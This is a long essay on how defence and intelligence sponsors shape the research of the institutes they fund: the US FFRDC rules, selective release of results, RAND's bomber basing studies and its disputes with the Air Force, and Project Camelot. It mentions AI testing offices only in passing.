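# Research institutes tied to defence and intelligence agencies: effects on their research, and lessons for evaluating frontier AI

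## What embedded research institutes are and how a sponsor can affect research

An embedded research institute is a research body that depends on a defence or intelligence agency for money, secret information or access to decisions, and whose staff work closely with that agency's officials. The sponsor is the agency that pays for the research and usually agrees its subject. The user is whoever acts on the results, often the sponsor but sometimes an official or a military service elsewhere in the government. Many of the best-known institutes are American and date from the Second World War or the decade after it, including the RAND Corporation, the Center for Naval Analyses and the Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A much newer group of government offices tests frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

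Governments set up such institutes because they want expert advice on matters they cannot discuss publicly, from people they cannot easily hire as civil servants. The institute gets steady funding and access to information that no outside scholar has, but in return it depends on an organisation with a stake in its findings. Whether that dependence distorts the research is an old dispute, which often conflates three separate problems: an institute can study the wrong questions, reach the wrong conclusions, or reach the right conclusions and keep them secret.

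### The main forms

The most formal arrangement is the federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a US non-government body with a long-term contract to serve one agency, special access to that agency's information, and limits on competing for other work. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment's background paper *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development* (1995) traces the defence centres to university groups of the Second World War. MIT's Radiation Laboratory led to the Lincoln Laboratory, and the Navy's Operations Research Group became the Center for Naval Analyses. More than 70 defence centres existed at some point between the start of the war and 1991, with a peak of 43 in 1972. By 1995 ten remained. Most of the others had lost their FFRDC status but continued to operate as for-profit or non-profit organisations.

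*Federal Research* (2019), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 42 FFRDCs across the federal government in May 2019. The Defense Department sponsored ten, almost the same ten as in 1995. The money it committed to them rose from about $2.7 billion in fiscal year 2013 to about $3.2 billion in 2018, not adjusted for inflation. Around 70 percent of that paid for ordinary defence work, and the rest covered intelligence programmes and capital equipment such as antennas. Five of the ten are "study and analysis centers", which people usually mean by "defence think tanks". They received only about 18 percent of the money for ordinary defence work, or $380 million in 2018. Laboratories received 27 percent, and centres that help the department specify, integrate and test its equipment received 55 percent.

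The institutes that advise on policy are a small part of the system. These study centres became known to the public in the 1950s because their long-range strategic studies sometimes contradicted established military policy. But according to the Office of Technology Assessment, such studies never occupied more than 1 percent of the centres' staff.

Some university laboratories under military contract are federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), including ones run by MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University used to be an FFRDC and now does defence work without that status. Friction at these laboratories is usually over classification, the legal restriction of information to people with a government security clearance. Universities came to see classified work as at odds with open inquiry, and the Office of Technology Assessment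 describes a gradual shift from university-run centres to independent non-profit corporations.

A think tank funded by grants has no sponsoring agreement and often no access to secret files. It applies to agencies, foundations and companies for money, one programme at a time, and can mostly publish what it likes. But its funding is insecure, and a funder who dislikes a report can let the grant expire instead of suppressing the report.

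The government can also do the work itself, through a testing office staffed by public employees. The department above the office has often bought, built or promoted what the office tests. The Office of Technology Assessment gives this as a reason for having outside centres, because an official or officer could find it difficult to judge equipment that his own boss had ordered. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are testing offices of this type, although the products they test come from private companies.

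### The FFRDC rules

The FFRDC rules are a serious attempt to set out what independence should mean for a body that serves a single agency. For decades there was no common policy, and agencies settled case by case who owned a centre's assets and who decided whether anyone outside the agency could see its studies. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy published a government-wide policy in 1984, which later became part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing.

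The central passage is section 35.017, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. Under it, an FFRDC exists to meet a long-term research need that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. The centre gets more access than an ordinary contractor to the agency's staff and premises, sensitive government files, and confidential data belonging to the agency's suppliers. In exchange, it must operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to the sponsoring agency.

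That wording is being replaced. *FAR Overhaul*, the government's shorter redraft of the regulation, moves the material to a new subpart 35.4, and DoD's *Class Deviation* instructed defence contracting officers to use the redraft as interim text from 1 February 2026. The formal rulemaking is still under way. Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), a law firm's running account, dates the proposed rules that include Part 35 to 18 September 2026 and warns that they go further than the interim text, so details may change. The interim text differs little in substance from the codified version, but it replaces a statement that it was "not the Government's intent" for a centre to use its privileged information to compete with the private sector with a rule that centres "must not" do so.

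Each centre and its agency sign a sponsoring agreement for up to five years at a time. The agreement, or the agency's own policies, must state the centre's purpose, set out how assets and reserves will be handled if the relationship ends, bar the centre from competing with other organisations for federal contracts, and specify whether it may work for anyone other than the agency. Three defence laboratories, including Lincoln, have a statutory exception that lets them respond to some research solicitations. Defence Department policy also rules out commercial work. The agency then awards the contract without competition.

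A centre with nothing to sell can see rival companies' secrets without exploiting them, and it can call a contractor's radar a failure without hoping to supply the replacement. One of GAO's examples is a 2016 study of how long-term budget trends would affect the Army. The Army gave the work to RAND's Arroyo Center because it required knowledge of defence planning scenarios, which would have given an ordinary contractor an advantage over its competitors. But the restrictions that guard against these conflicts of interest also leave a centre with few other customers, which makes it more dependent on its sponsor.

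Before renewing an agreement, the sponsor must conduct a comprehensive review of whether the need still exists, whether other sources could meet it, whether the management controls costs, and how well the centre serves the sponsor, including its ability to maintain "objectivity" and "independence". The head of the sponsoring agency decides whether to renew, so the sponsor judges the centre's independence, including its independence from the sponsor.

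GAO's description of these reviews is not very reassuring on that point. The officials who commission projects fill in questionnaires about quality, responsiveness, value and timeliness. The 2014 reviews of two of the RAND centres recorded "overwhelmingly positive" answers. The Air Force's 2015 review of a third, Project Air Force, highlighted 28 of 207 completed projects, and an Air Force official told the auditors that RAND had collected the examples. Neither the department nor the sponsors tracked whether anyone carried out the centres' recommendations, though RAND had begun tracking this for one centre and several sponsors were considering it. Sponsors' satisfaction is decent evidence that the work is useful but weak evidence of independence, since an institute that gave its sponsor only good news would presumably score well too.

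The centres' conflict-of-interest policies mostly cover ties to companies. The centres screen employees for shareholdings, second jobs and relatives in industry. The Institute for Defense Analyses can waive a holding of less than $15,000 in a single company, and a RAND employee who inherited stock during a project sold it. In the one example involving a sponsor, a Center for Naval Analyses employee whose spouse worked for the Navy moved to a different project. However, the policies do not treat an institute's own reliance on its sponsor as a conflict. Defence officials told GAO that the sponsor's degree of control over a centre's business affairs can limit the risk of organisational conflicts. Such control is a reasonable safeguard against contractors' influence, but not against the sponsor's own.

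*FAR Overhaul* contains very little on publication. A general rule for research contracts states that agencies "should" share results with other government bodies and the private sector, subject to national security rules. The FFRDC subpart gives centres no right to publish, and centres owe their duty of full disclosure to the sponsoring agency, not to the public.

### Three effects and their channels

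An *effect on questions* occurs when the sponsor's interests change what researchers study. Sponsors have this effect mainly by choosing topics. Between fiscal years 2013 and 2017 the five study centres began about 600 defence projects a year, and GAO found that the department had asked for about 93 percent of them. The primary sponsor also approves each project before it goes on contract. Congress capped the study centres at 1,125 staff-years of technical work annually, and officials have said that demand for the defence centres significantly exceeds their overall ceiling. Questions that nobody in the department wants answered therefore have to compete with requested work for limited staff time.

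An agency that pays for research on its problems ought to have a large say in which ones are studied. The drawback is that some studies are never proposed, and these leave no record.

An *effect on findings* occurs when the tie to a sponsor changes the conclusion that researchers reach on a given question. This is what most people mean by bias. A sponsor can demand a conclusion outright, but the instruction may leave a record. Hiring and security clearances can influence findings less visibly. People who dislike the sponsor's mission do not apply, and an institute has reasons to prefer staff who get on with its client, so the team may share the sponsor's assumptions before anyone has looked at the data. The government decides who may hold a clearance, and a researcher who loses it can no longer do the job. Clearances also weaken outside criticism, because officials can always answer that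 the critic has not seen the classified material, which may be true but irrelevant to the criticism.

A sponsor can also affect research through contract renewal. Contracts have a five-year term, but individual projects are much shorter. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that less than a tenth of the defence centres' funding came from dedicated lines in the budget. Most came from the programmes the centres worked on, so an analyst assessing a weapon may be paid from that weapon's budget.

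An *effect on publication* changes which findings outsiders can read. It occurs through pre-publication review, in which the sponsor reads a draft before release. The legitimate purpose is to catch secrets, but a reviewer looking for secrets also comes across embarrassing material, and readers of the finished report cannot tell whether a deletion removed a secret or an embarrassment. Delaying a report can be as effective as refusing to release it, particularly if it comes out after the decision it concerns.

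Self-censorship can produce all three effects. Researchers drop a topic, soften a conclusion or never submit a paper, without being told to, because they expect the sponsor to dislike it. This can happen even when the sponsor sincerely wants candour.

These effects need different remedies. Unrestricted funding would widen the range of questions studied but would not release a report that the sponsor has withheld. A right to publish, fixed in advance, would help with release but would not change how subjects are chosen. Distorted findings call for outsiders with enough access to redo the work.

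### How close should advisers be?

Two scholars of science policy give reasons to doubt that more distance from a sponsor is enough to protect an institute's research. Around 2000, the political scientist David Guston developed the idea of the "boundary organisation", a body that sits between science and politics. According to Guston, such a body produces things that both sides can use, such as an agreed assessment. It involves people from both sides as well as professional mediators, and it is accountable to each side separately. The separate accountability is the most important of these features. Guston draws on principal–agent theory, the economics of one party acting on another's behalf, and treats the organisation as an agent with two principals. In his account, it stays stable while scientists and politicians both believe that it serves them, and when one side puts pressure on it, the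 other resists.

By that standard, many embedded institutes are unbalanced. An FFRDC answers to its sponsor through a contract, a review and a budget, but it answers to other scientists only to the extent that they can read its work. Classification can reduce those readers to a small circle of cleared peers who may depend on the same sponsor.

Sheila Jasanoff's *The Fifth Branch* (1990) examined the scientific committees that advise American regulators such as the Environmental Protection Agency. She argued that advisers negotiate with officials over what counts as enough evidence and which issues are scientific, rather than handing them finished facts to apply. She also found that advice often held up best where there was room for that negotiation. If she is right, a sponsor's involvement in framing a study is not by itself a sign of corruption, and research could never be completely separated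 from its sponsor. But the committees she studied worked largely where companies, campaigners and courts could see and challenge the results. Classified studies face no such challenge, so her argument applies only partly to defence research.

Intelligence agencies have had their own version of this dispute since 1949. That year, Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who later ran the Central Intelligence Agency's (CIA's) Board of National Estimates, published *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*. He wanted analysts close enough to policymakers to get guidance but not so close that they lost their objectivity. Later readers treated this as a simpler argument for keeping analysts at a distance. Willmoore Kendall, reviewing the book at the time, rejected Kent's whole picture. He argued that analysts should help leaders shape events, and that those who stand apart from policy produce facts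 nobody needs. When Robert Gates headed the CIA's analysis in the 1980s, he pushed its analysts to focus more on what officials needed. The political scientist Richard Betts has since argued that analysts can't be relevant without some risk of politicisation.

The standard counterexample is the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which was badly wrong in the direction the White House favoured. The official inquiries found no case of policymakers pressing analysts into changing a judgment, though the 2005 presidential commission did describe an environment that discouraged scepticism. Joshua Rovner's *Fixing the Facts* (2011) predicts that leaders put pressure on intelligence agencies when they have committed themselves in public and face serious domestic opposition. Those conditions seem a better guide to the risk than how close analysts are to policymakers. Closeness helps most when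 researchers are deciding what to study, but it becomes most dangerous once the user has announced a policy and needs support for it.

### Why influence is hard to prove

Suppose an air force that believes in bombers pays an institute whose reports favour bombers. The money may have changed the analysts' minds. It is just as possible that the air force chose analysts who already agreed with it, in which case they are all sincere and would have written the same report without the money. A correlation between funding and conclusions is consistent with both explanations. Selecting analysts this way still does harm, because the sponsor decides which honest opinions get staff, data and a hearing, but telling researchers to be more honest would not solve that problem.

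A sponsor's effect on a study is hard to isolate because there is rarely an unsponsored study of the same question to compare it with. When the data are secret, there usually can't be one. The remaining evidence is indirect. It comes from successive drafts of a report, letters between the institute and its sponsor, and cases where the sponsor changed but the staff stayed the same, or where two teams worked on the same problem. Much of this evidence becomes public only through declassification decades later, or through a dispute.

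Selective release makes matters worse because it can mislead readers even when every report is accurate. In an invented example, an institute completes 20 accurate evaluations of equipment for its sponsor, of which 10 are favourable and 10 unfavourable. The sponsor releases 9 of the favourable reports and 3 of the unfavourable ones. Readers who see only those 12 reports conclude that 25 percent of the evaluations were unfavourable, when the true figure is 50 percent.

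In general, if *p* is the true share of unfavourable results, and the sponsor releases a fraction *u* of the unfavourable reports and *f* of the favourable ones, then

share that readers see = *pu* / (*pu* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The distortion depends on the ratio of *u* to *f*, so a sponsor who released only a third of the good reports and a third of the bad ones would not, on average, mislead readers about the proportion of each. Readers do not normally know the ratio. From the 12 reports alone, they cannot distinguish selective release from softened findings, or from equipment that really does fail only a quarter of the time. If they also know that there were 20 evaluations, they can work out that 8 are missing and that the true rate must lie between 15 percent (3 of 20) and 55 percent (11 of 20). That range is wide, but knowing it gives readers a reason not to rely on the 25 percent figure.

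Antidepressant trials are a real case with this structure. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared 74 trials registered with the US drug regulator with what journals had published. The regulator had judged 38 positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a form that suggested a positive result, and 3 were published as not positive. The 22 unpublished trials are an effect on publication, while the 11 look much more like an effect on findings. Turner's team could separate the two effects only because companies had to register their trials with the regulator, which kept its own assessment of each one, and defence research has no public equivalent of that record.

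We usually can't find out people's motives or which studies were never written, so it makes sense to ask about things that leave a record. Who chose the subject? Who could publish? Who outside the institute and its sponsor could check the work, and did they have the same data? Were unwelcome findings made public, did anyone act on them, and did the people responsible for them keep their contracts and clearances?

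## RAND and the US Air Force, 1946–1966

The RAND Corporation took most of its money from the US Air Force until 1962. The Atlantic's *The Rand Corporation and Our Policy Makers* (1963) called it the most influential of more than 150 non-profit bodies doing strategic research. RAND is still the usual example of an institute that told its sponsor unwelcome things, and it deserves much of that reputation. But its researchers mostly disagreed with the Air Force about how to prepare for nuclear war from the air, and much less often about whether air power should take priority.

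### A contract with few instructions

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces in the Second World War, wanted civilian scientists to keep working for the service in peacetime. In October 1945 he met Edward Bowles, an MIT researcher who advised the service, and three men from the Douglas Aircraft Company, including the engineer Franklin Collbohm. They planned Project RAND, short for "research and development". By March 1946 it was running as a separate division of Douglas. *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997) quotes the contract as promising the Air Force "independent objective analyses".

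The arrangement with Douglas lasted two years. The company sold aircraft to the Air Force, and its managers came to fear that housing the Air Force's privileged adviser would look like a conflict of interest and lose it orders. RAND's researchers also disliked working in a firm built around products. In May 1948 RAND became a non-profit corporation independent of Douglas, though still tied to the Air Force as before. Collbohm was its president, and the Ford Foundation provided a large interest-free loan.

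RAND chose many of its own subjects. RAND's *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), an anniversary volume, lists this as a founding principle, along with a broad mandate, an emphasis on long-term problems and ready access to decision-makers. Anniversary volumes tend to flatter, but Frank Stanton, who chaired RAND's board in the 1960s, gave a similar account, with some qualifications, in a Columbia University oral history (2006). He remembered that senior Air Force leaders met the board and that promising officers moved to Santa Monica, where RAND had its offices. He said RAND generally discussed its ideas for studies with the Air Force, "so they knew what we were spending their money for". He also wanted a reserve, something like an endowment, for work that didn't interest the Air Force. Even so, early RAND had far more freedom than the study centres that GAO audited, which worked almost entirely on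 projects the department had requested.

The Air Force could also request specific studies. RAND's first report, in 1946, was a 324-page study of whether an artificial satellite was feasible. General Curtis LeMay wanted it within three weeks because the Navy had ordered satellite studies too, and RAND delivered it two days before the Navy's contractors delivered theirs. Although rivalry with the Navy motivated the request, RAND's engineers correctly concluded that existing technology could put a satellite into orbit.

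RAND's budget gives a rough idea of its priorities. In early 1949 the missile, electronics and aircraft departments together received 62 percent of research spending, while social science and economics received 17 percent.

### Systems analysis

During the war, operations researchers had worked out how to get more from existing forces, such as the B-29 bombers. RAND wanted to help choose future forces, against an enemy who would adapt to them, and called this work systems analysis. To support it, RAND's mathematicians developed tools such as linear programming, which finds the best use of limited resources, and dynamic programming, which finds the best sequence of decisions.

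The analyst first sets an objective and a way to measure success, such as destroying a given share of a list of targets. He then sets out several complete systems that could achieve it. A complete bomber system includes tankers, bases, fuel, crews and defences as well as the bombers, and its cost includes the aircraft that the enemy will probably destroy. Next he calculates what each system would cost to do the same job, or how much each could do with the same money. Finally, he varies the assumptions he is unsure of, such as how many bombs the enemy has, to see whether the ranking changes.

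Choosing the objective turned out to be the hardest part of the analysis. RAND's researchers could maximise many things, and it was often unclear which one mattered. They called this the "specification problem". A sponsor's values can enter the analysis at this point, before any calculation, and better mathematics will not remove them.

### Paxson's bombing study

The mathematician Edwin Paxson led RAND's first large systems analysis, on the strategic bombing of the Soviet Union. His team finished it after the Soviet atomic test of August 1949. They compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs, looking for the most damage per dollar in a single-strike campaign. The best combination was a very large fleet of cheap, mass-produced bombers of the Second World War type.

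Air Force officers, almost all of them pilots, had hoped the study would support an aircraft far more advanced than any then flying. They "hated the study", Fred Kaplan wrote in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983).

The study's finding was unwelcome to the Air Force, but the study was also bad. Hounshell, relying on the historian David Jardini, calls it a "debacle" with badly flawed assumptions. Paxson's team took no account of how little fissile material the United States had. When atomic bombs are scarce, a cheap bomber that fails to get through wastes a bomb much more valuable than the aircraft. The Air Force therefore had both good and bad reasons to reject the work, and we can't tell from its reaction which ones counted.

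RAND kept its contract, and its staff reviewed their methods at length. A second very broad study, on air defence, also disappointed them in 1951. They then gave up on a general theory of air warfare and turned to narrower problems with large potential benefits. As far as the record shows, they made this change because the broad method had failed, without pressure from the Air Force. The change still affected which questions RAND asked, since a study of a narrow problem usually starts from the sponsor's existing plans.

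### The bomber basing study

The most famous of the narrower studies began in the summer of 1951, when the Air Staff, the service's headquarters, asked for help choosing overseas bomber bases. According to RAND, Air Force planners expected the study to recommend the bases that would make bombers most effective in an attack, and implicitly assumed that the bombers would take off before Soviet bombs arrived. The team, led by Albert Wohlstetter, instead asked how many bombers would survive if the Soviet Union struck them on the ground.

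The classified final report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (R-266; Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), compared four ways of dealing with the distance between American bomber bases and Soviet targets. The Air Force's main bomber in 1956 would be the B-47, with about 1,600 in service, including the reconnaissance version. It could fly 1,750 nautical miles to a target and return without refuelling, but Soviet industrial targets were between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from its American bases. The existing plan was therefore to move the bombers overseas when war began and fight from there.

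| System | In wartime | Finding of Wohlstetter and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced overseas bases | Bombers operate from bases close to the Soviet Union | Acceptable against a small Soviet attack, very costly against a large one |
| Intermediate overseas bases | Bombers operate from bases further back | Worst result: long flights, and bases still vulnerable |
| US bases with air refuelling | Tankers refuel the bombers in flight | Safer, but far too expensive |
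| US bases with ground refuelling | Bombers stop briefly at overseas bases for fuel | Preferred: cheapest, and least sensitive to the size of the Soviet attack |

Air refuelling was expensive because each extra tanker added less range than the one before. A B-47 system that could reach targets 3,600 nautical miles away cost three times as much as one limited to the bomber's own range, and one that could reach 5,200 nautical miles cost ten times as much. Equipping a refuelling base on the ground added only about 15 percent to the three-year cost of a bomber wing, excluding the costs of defence and expected damage. For a campaign to destroy 80 percent of a set of Soviet industrial targets, the air-refuelled system cost 3.2 times as much as the ground-refuelled one.

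The team calculated that, even at bases at home with the defences planned for 1956, a single mass attack could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers if the Soviet Union used 120 bombs. Losses fell below 20 percent if crews had enough warning to fly the aircraft away, but most overseas bases would never get that much warning. Bombers that stopped overseas only to refuel would be on the ground near Soviet territory for two or three hours, and the enemy would have to guess when and where.

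The team gave the rival options a fair hearing. They designed an improved version of the overseas system, with more radar, interceptors and blast protection. This raised the cost of each bomber bought by 30 percent but cut the cost of each bomber that survived to fight by 35 percent. Since

cost per surviving bomber = cost per bomber bought / share surviving,

the improvements must have doubled the share surviving (1.30 / 0.65 = 2). Against 30 Soviet bombs and 200 bombers, this improved system did better than air refuelling and worse than ground refuelling. Against 120 bombs and 400 bombers, its cost rose to the level of the air-refuelled system.

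The R-266 team also addressed an objection that the Air Force took seriously, that bombers based overseas could fly more often. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952), in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, had already considered a force that could mount two and a half times as many strikes from overseas as from home. R-266 found that even if overseas bombers flew twice as often, the ground-refuelled force still destroyed targets faster for the same budget, because the overseas system had to spend so much on supplies, on defences, and on bombers that the enemy would destroy on the ground.

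Paxson had searched for the single best design among hundreds of thousands. Wohlstetter's team compared a few systems that used the same aircraft, and looked for one that would still work if their guesses about the enemy were wrong. Their recommendation was also much easier for the Air Force to accept, because it only required giving up a deployment plan, whereas Paxson's result would have denied pilots the aircraft they wanted. It needed roughly the number of bombers already planned, somewhat fewer tankers, and overseas sites that the Air Force intended to use anyway.

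RAND's anniversary volume says the proposal was still unpopular with many in the Air Force, and that the researchers made few friends by pressing it so aggressively. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, helped them by asking in 1952 for the work to go faster. By RAND's own account, the team briefed the results throughout the Air Staff and at various commands.

By the time R-266 appeared in April 1954, the Air Force had stopped relying solely on overseas operating bases and planned to fly some medium-bomber wings from the United States, refuelling on the ground abroad. It is uncertain how much RAND contributed to this change. Wohlstetter and colleagues themselves attributed it to the growing Soviet nuclear stockpile, which the Air Force could see without RAND's help. The team's preferred system did not last long. By the early 1960s the Air Force depended heavily on longer-range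 B-52s with jet tankers, which was closer to the option the team had found too expensive for the B-47. RAND's anniversary volume wrongly describes R-266 as a call for more tankers.

The lasting principle was that a nuclear force deters an attack only if enough of it would survive one. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950s and 1960s* (1956) followed this up with 50 measures to protect bombers based in the United States.

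### The question outside the contract

Wohlstetter and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied the choice of bases, not bombers, and that nearly all their simulated campaigns targeted Soviet industry. Every system they compared was a way of destroying that industry from the air. They did not examine whether destroying it would win a war or whether long-range bombing should be the centre of American strategy.

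Other people in the government were asking whether an atomic offensive would defeat the Soviet Union. In 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon concluded that the planned offensive would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, and the same year the Navy attacked the Air Force's bomber programme before Congress. A RAND paper addressed the question directly only decades later. *Strategic bombing and the thermonuclear breakthrough* (Lewis, 1981) argued that an atomic attack would probably not have knocked the Soviet Union out of a major war, and that it was unfortunate that nuclear air power had become the core of Western defence.

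RAND allowed its staff to write about limited war. Bernard Brodie, one of its strategists, argued for limited-war forces in *Strategy in the Missile Age* (1959). But the large quantitative studies, which influenced the Air Force most, took the bombing mission as given.

Shared belief seems to explain this better than pressure does, since even fiercely independent researchers may never argue about a premise they all accept. Many RAND researchers thought they were helping to save the human race, and Hounshell argues that Cold War assumptions shaped the problems they chose and the results they produced. One influence on the researchers was Nathan Leites's *The Operational Code of the Politburo* (1951), which drew rules of Soviet conduct from the writings of Lenin and Stalin, including the rule that the Party must always try to gain control of any country, however backward. In four years of research,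 Hounshell came across no member of RAND's 1950s research staff who did not praise the book.

Researchers also faced restraints inside RAND. Carl Builder, a long-serving analyst, wrote in the anniversary volume that people with radical ideas had to get past sceptical colleagues and "a nervous management" before they could argue with the Air Force. The managers' worry about upsetting a client is close to self-censorship. In the 1960s some researchers proposed large floating bases as a cheaper alternative to aircraft carriers and other ways of moving forces. The services never supported the idea enough for it to be thoroughly evaluated.

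### Publication and outside checks

RAND's researchers could publish a great deal, though usually not the studies that affected decisions. They openly published their mathematical methods and much of their work on the Soviet economy, and other scholars used both. The Air Force controlled the release of classified work and sometimes withheld it for decades. It did not declassify *Preservation of Tactical Air Combat Potential in Western Europe* (Baldwin and Davis, 1954) until October 2017.

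RAND also imposed its own restrictions. Two months before R-266 appeared, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defences recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against a ballistic missile that arrived without warning, and that the Soviet Union might have one by the end of the decade. The cover page is marked "For RAND Use Only" and forbids citing the paper outside RAND. Wohlstetter and Hoffman described the paper as a first and somewhat primitive look, which is an innocent reason to restrict it, but the restriction meant that no outsider could compare it with R-266.

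The people who checked R-266 had clearances. A separate RAND team confirmed its findings on the vulnerability of American bases, and officers from the Air Staff and the bomber command helped with the work. Wohlstetter later made the general argument publicly in "The Delicate Balance of Terror" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1959), and he defended it against an Air Force general in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*. Readers could dispute his reasoning but did not have the loss estimates it was based on.

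Herman Kahn, RAND's best-known writer on nuclear war, tested the limits of what its staff could publish. In a 1958 paper advocating shelters, he implied that one RAND manager was unhappy about the paper's distribution outside the Air Force. Two years later he published *On Thermonuclear War* with a university press rather than as an official RAND product.

### The struggle with the Air Force

In 1961 the new Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, brought many RAND researchers into the Pentagon. They introduced program budgeting, which groups military spending by purpose instead of by service and plans it several years ahead. RAND's economists had developed the method for the Air Force, which turned it down. McNamara imposed it on all the services, including the Air Force. The services resented the new analysts for years, and the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office gives the years 1965–1968 the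 heading "'Systems Analysis' Becomes a Fighting Term".

McNamara's office also began to pay RAND for research, later including its interviews with Viet Cong prisoners and defectors. The work the office funded often conflicted with the Air Force's views. To the Air Force, the institute it had created and still largely funded was now supplying arguments to the officials who were overruling it.

Congress was meanwhile pressing the Air Force to spend less on outside consultants, and Eugene Zuckert, the Secretary of the Air Force, tried to rein RAND in. In April 1962 Zuckert's deputy, Max Golden, met Collbohm to look for a compromise. Collbohm told him that the Air Force had to either give RAND what it wanted or close it down immediately. Golden gave in. He reported to Zuckert that he had accepted the old terms "with a gun at our head", and complained that the Air Force, unlike RAND, could not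 put the national interest at risk.

RAND won, though nothing in the account suggests that a clause in its contract protected it. Collbohm could threaten to close RAND because the Air Force had no substitute. The Air Force then began to build one by developing much of its own capacity for systems analysis.

RAND responded by finding other customers, and in 1966 it decided to move into research on domestic social policy. Henry Rowen, who co-wrote R-266, succeeded Collbohm as president and pushed the change hard. In 1968 RAND and New York City set up a joint institute to modernise the city's agencies. Until 1962 most of RAND's money had come from the Air Force. By the late 1970s it was spending as much on domestic research as on national security. Then defence budgets rose under President Reagan, and national security climbed back to roughly 80 percent of the total. RAND remained less dependent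 on the Air Force, but it again relied mainly on defence work.

Historians disagree about how independent RAND was. Bruce L. R. Smith's *The RAND Corporation* (1966) is the classic favourable account. Smith made the basing study his main case and credited the result to a broad contract, long-standing trust and access to officials at many levels. Jardini's 1996 dissertation, *Out of the Blue Yonder*, is more critical. It describes the failure of Paxson's study and the quarrel with the Air Force. It also follows RAND veterans into President Johnson's administration, where they used RAND's methods to rein in the Community Action Programs, part of his campaign against poverty. Hounshell, who worked with Jardini, thinks the attention given to the basing study has distorted accounts of RAND's history, because the study was a tiny fraction of RAND's work.

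Smith seems right about what the arrangement could achieve. RAND told the Air Force that its war plan would leave most of its bombers exposed to destruction on the ground, and kept its contract and access. But the Air Force had asked the question, and its chief of staff took an interest in the answer. The conflict of the 1960s is a harder test of RAND's independence, because by then its work was helping the Air Force's rivals inside the Pentagon. Jardini's evidence suggests that RAND's independence then depended on being difficult to replace and having another willing funder.

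## Counter-insurgency research: Project Camelot and RAND's Viet Cong interviews

In the early 1960s American officials expected to face more guerrilla wars, and the Pentagon began paying social scientists to explain why people rebel. Analysts can calculate how many bombers will survive an attack, but they have no agreed method for working out why a peasant joins a revolt, and the true answer may embarrass the sponsor's allies. The Army's Project Camelot collapsed in 1965, before collecting any data, in a dispute over who was behind the research and why. RAND researchers drew opposite conclusions from interviews with members of the Viet Cong, the communist-led insurgents in South Vietnam, and the more hopeful conclusion brought in far more money.

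### The Army's study of revolution

The Special Operations Research Office (SORO) was part of American University in Washington and depended on Army funding. *Project Camelot* (Sztankai, 2024) reports that SORO studied insurgency, unconventional warfare and psychological operations for the Army, including the psychological weak points of foreign populations. In 1964 SORO began planning Camelot, a study of whether a model of society could predict violent revolution and show governments how to avert it.

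Rohde's *Counterinsurgency on Contract* (2007) reconstructs the plan for Project Camelot from the archives of SORO, the Army and the State Department. The budget was $4 million to $6 million over three to four years. SORO expected the work to take about 140 person-years and produce at least 40 reports by July 1968. At that size, Camelot would have been the largest American social science project since the Second World War.

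In the first year the researchers would build a model from existing theory, mainly that of the political scientist Harry Eckstein. He separated the *preconditions* of a revolution, such as deep divisions in a society, from its *precipitants*, the events that set off the violence. They would then write 21 case studies of internal wars since 1940 to find out which preconditions mattered. Next they would study in detail five countries that seemed close to revolution; the first candidates were Bolivia, Colombia, Paraguay, Peru and Venezuela. Finally, they would test the revised model on a single country. This test was a sensible safeguard, because a model fitted to past revolutions will usually seem to explain them.

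Camelot was unclassified, and SORO planned to publish each country study. SORO sent a description of the project, reprinted in *Project Camelot and Chile*, to scholars who might attend a four-week conference in August 1965. The project's director, Rex Hopper, was a sociologist who had studied Latin American revolutions since the 1930s. He invited dozens of Americans and a few foreigners as consultants.

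### Exposure in Chile

Chile was not on the list of candidate countries. But Hugo Nutini, an anthropologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was going there in the spring of 1965 and arranged with SORO to ask whether some research might be feasible. He told Chilean academics and officials that the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, was paying for the project. The sociologist Johan Galtung, then a visiting professor in Chile, knew this was false because he had recently turned down Hopper's invitation to join and still had SORO's task statement, which named the Army as sponsor.

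Galtung showed Chilean scholars what Nutini had concealed. A committee of the Chamber of Deputies announced an investigation, and left-wing and right-wing newspapers wrote of a "Pentagon plot". The American ambassador, who had not known about Nutini's visit, sent angry cables to Washington. On 8 July 1965, a few hours before a congressional inquiry was to begin, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cancelled Camelot.

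Rohde argues that the outcry gave the State Department a chance to act on an older grievance. Its officials resented the Pentagon's growing role in foreign policy and had no power to stop military research abroad. The Pentagon had more than $20 million for social research in 1965, while the State Department's intelligence bureau had $125,000. Diplomats, too, had already limited Camelot's scope for reasons unrelated to science. The State Department had asked the Army to leave out French-Canadian separatism for fear of offending Canada, and the Army agreed in June.

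### The charge against the question

The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz, who edited *The Rise and Fall of Project Camelot* (1967), made the best-known criticism of the research itself. He argued that the project treated revolution as a kind of illness that social science would help prevent. On this view, the Army did not need to interfere with the results, because the design already assumed that stability was good and that the US Army should help preserve it. Horowitz reported that Galtung, too, objected to the assumption that the American Army was a force for progress.

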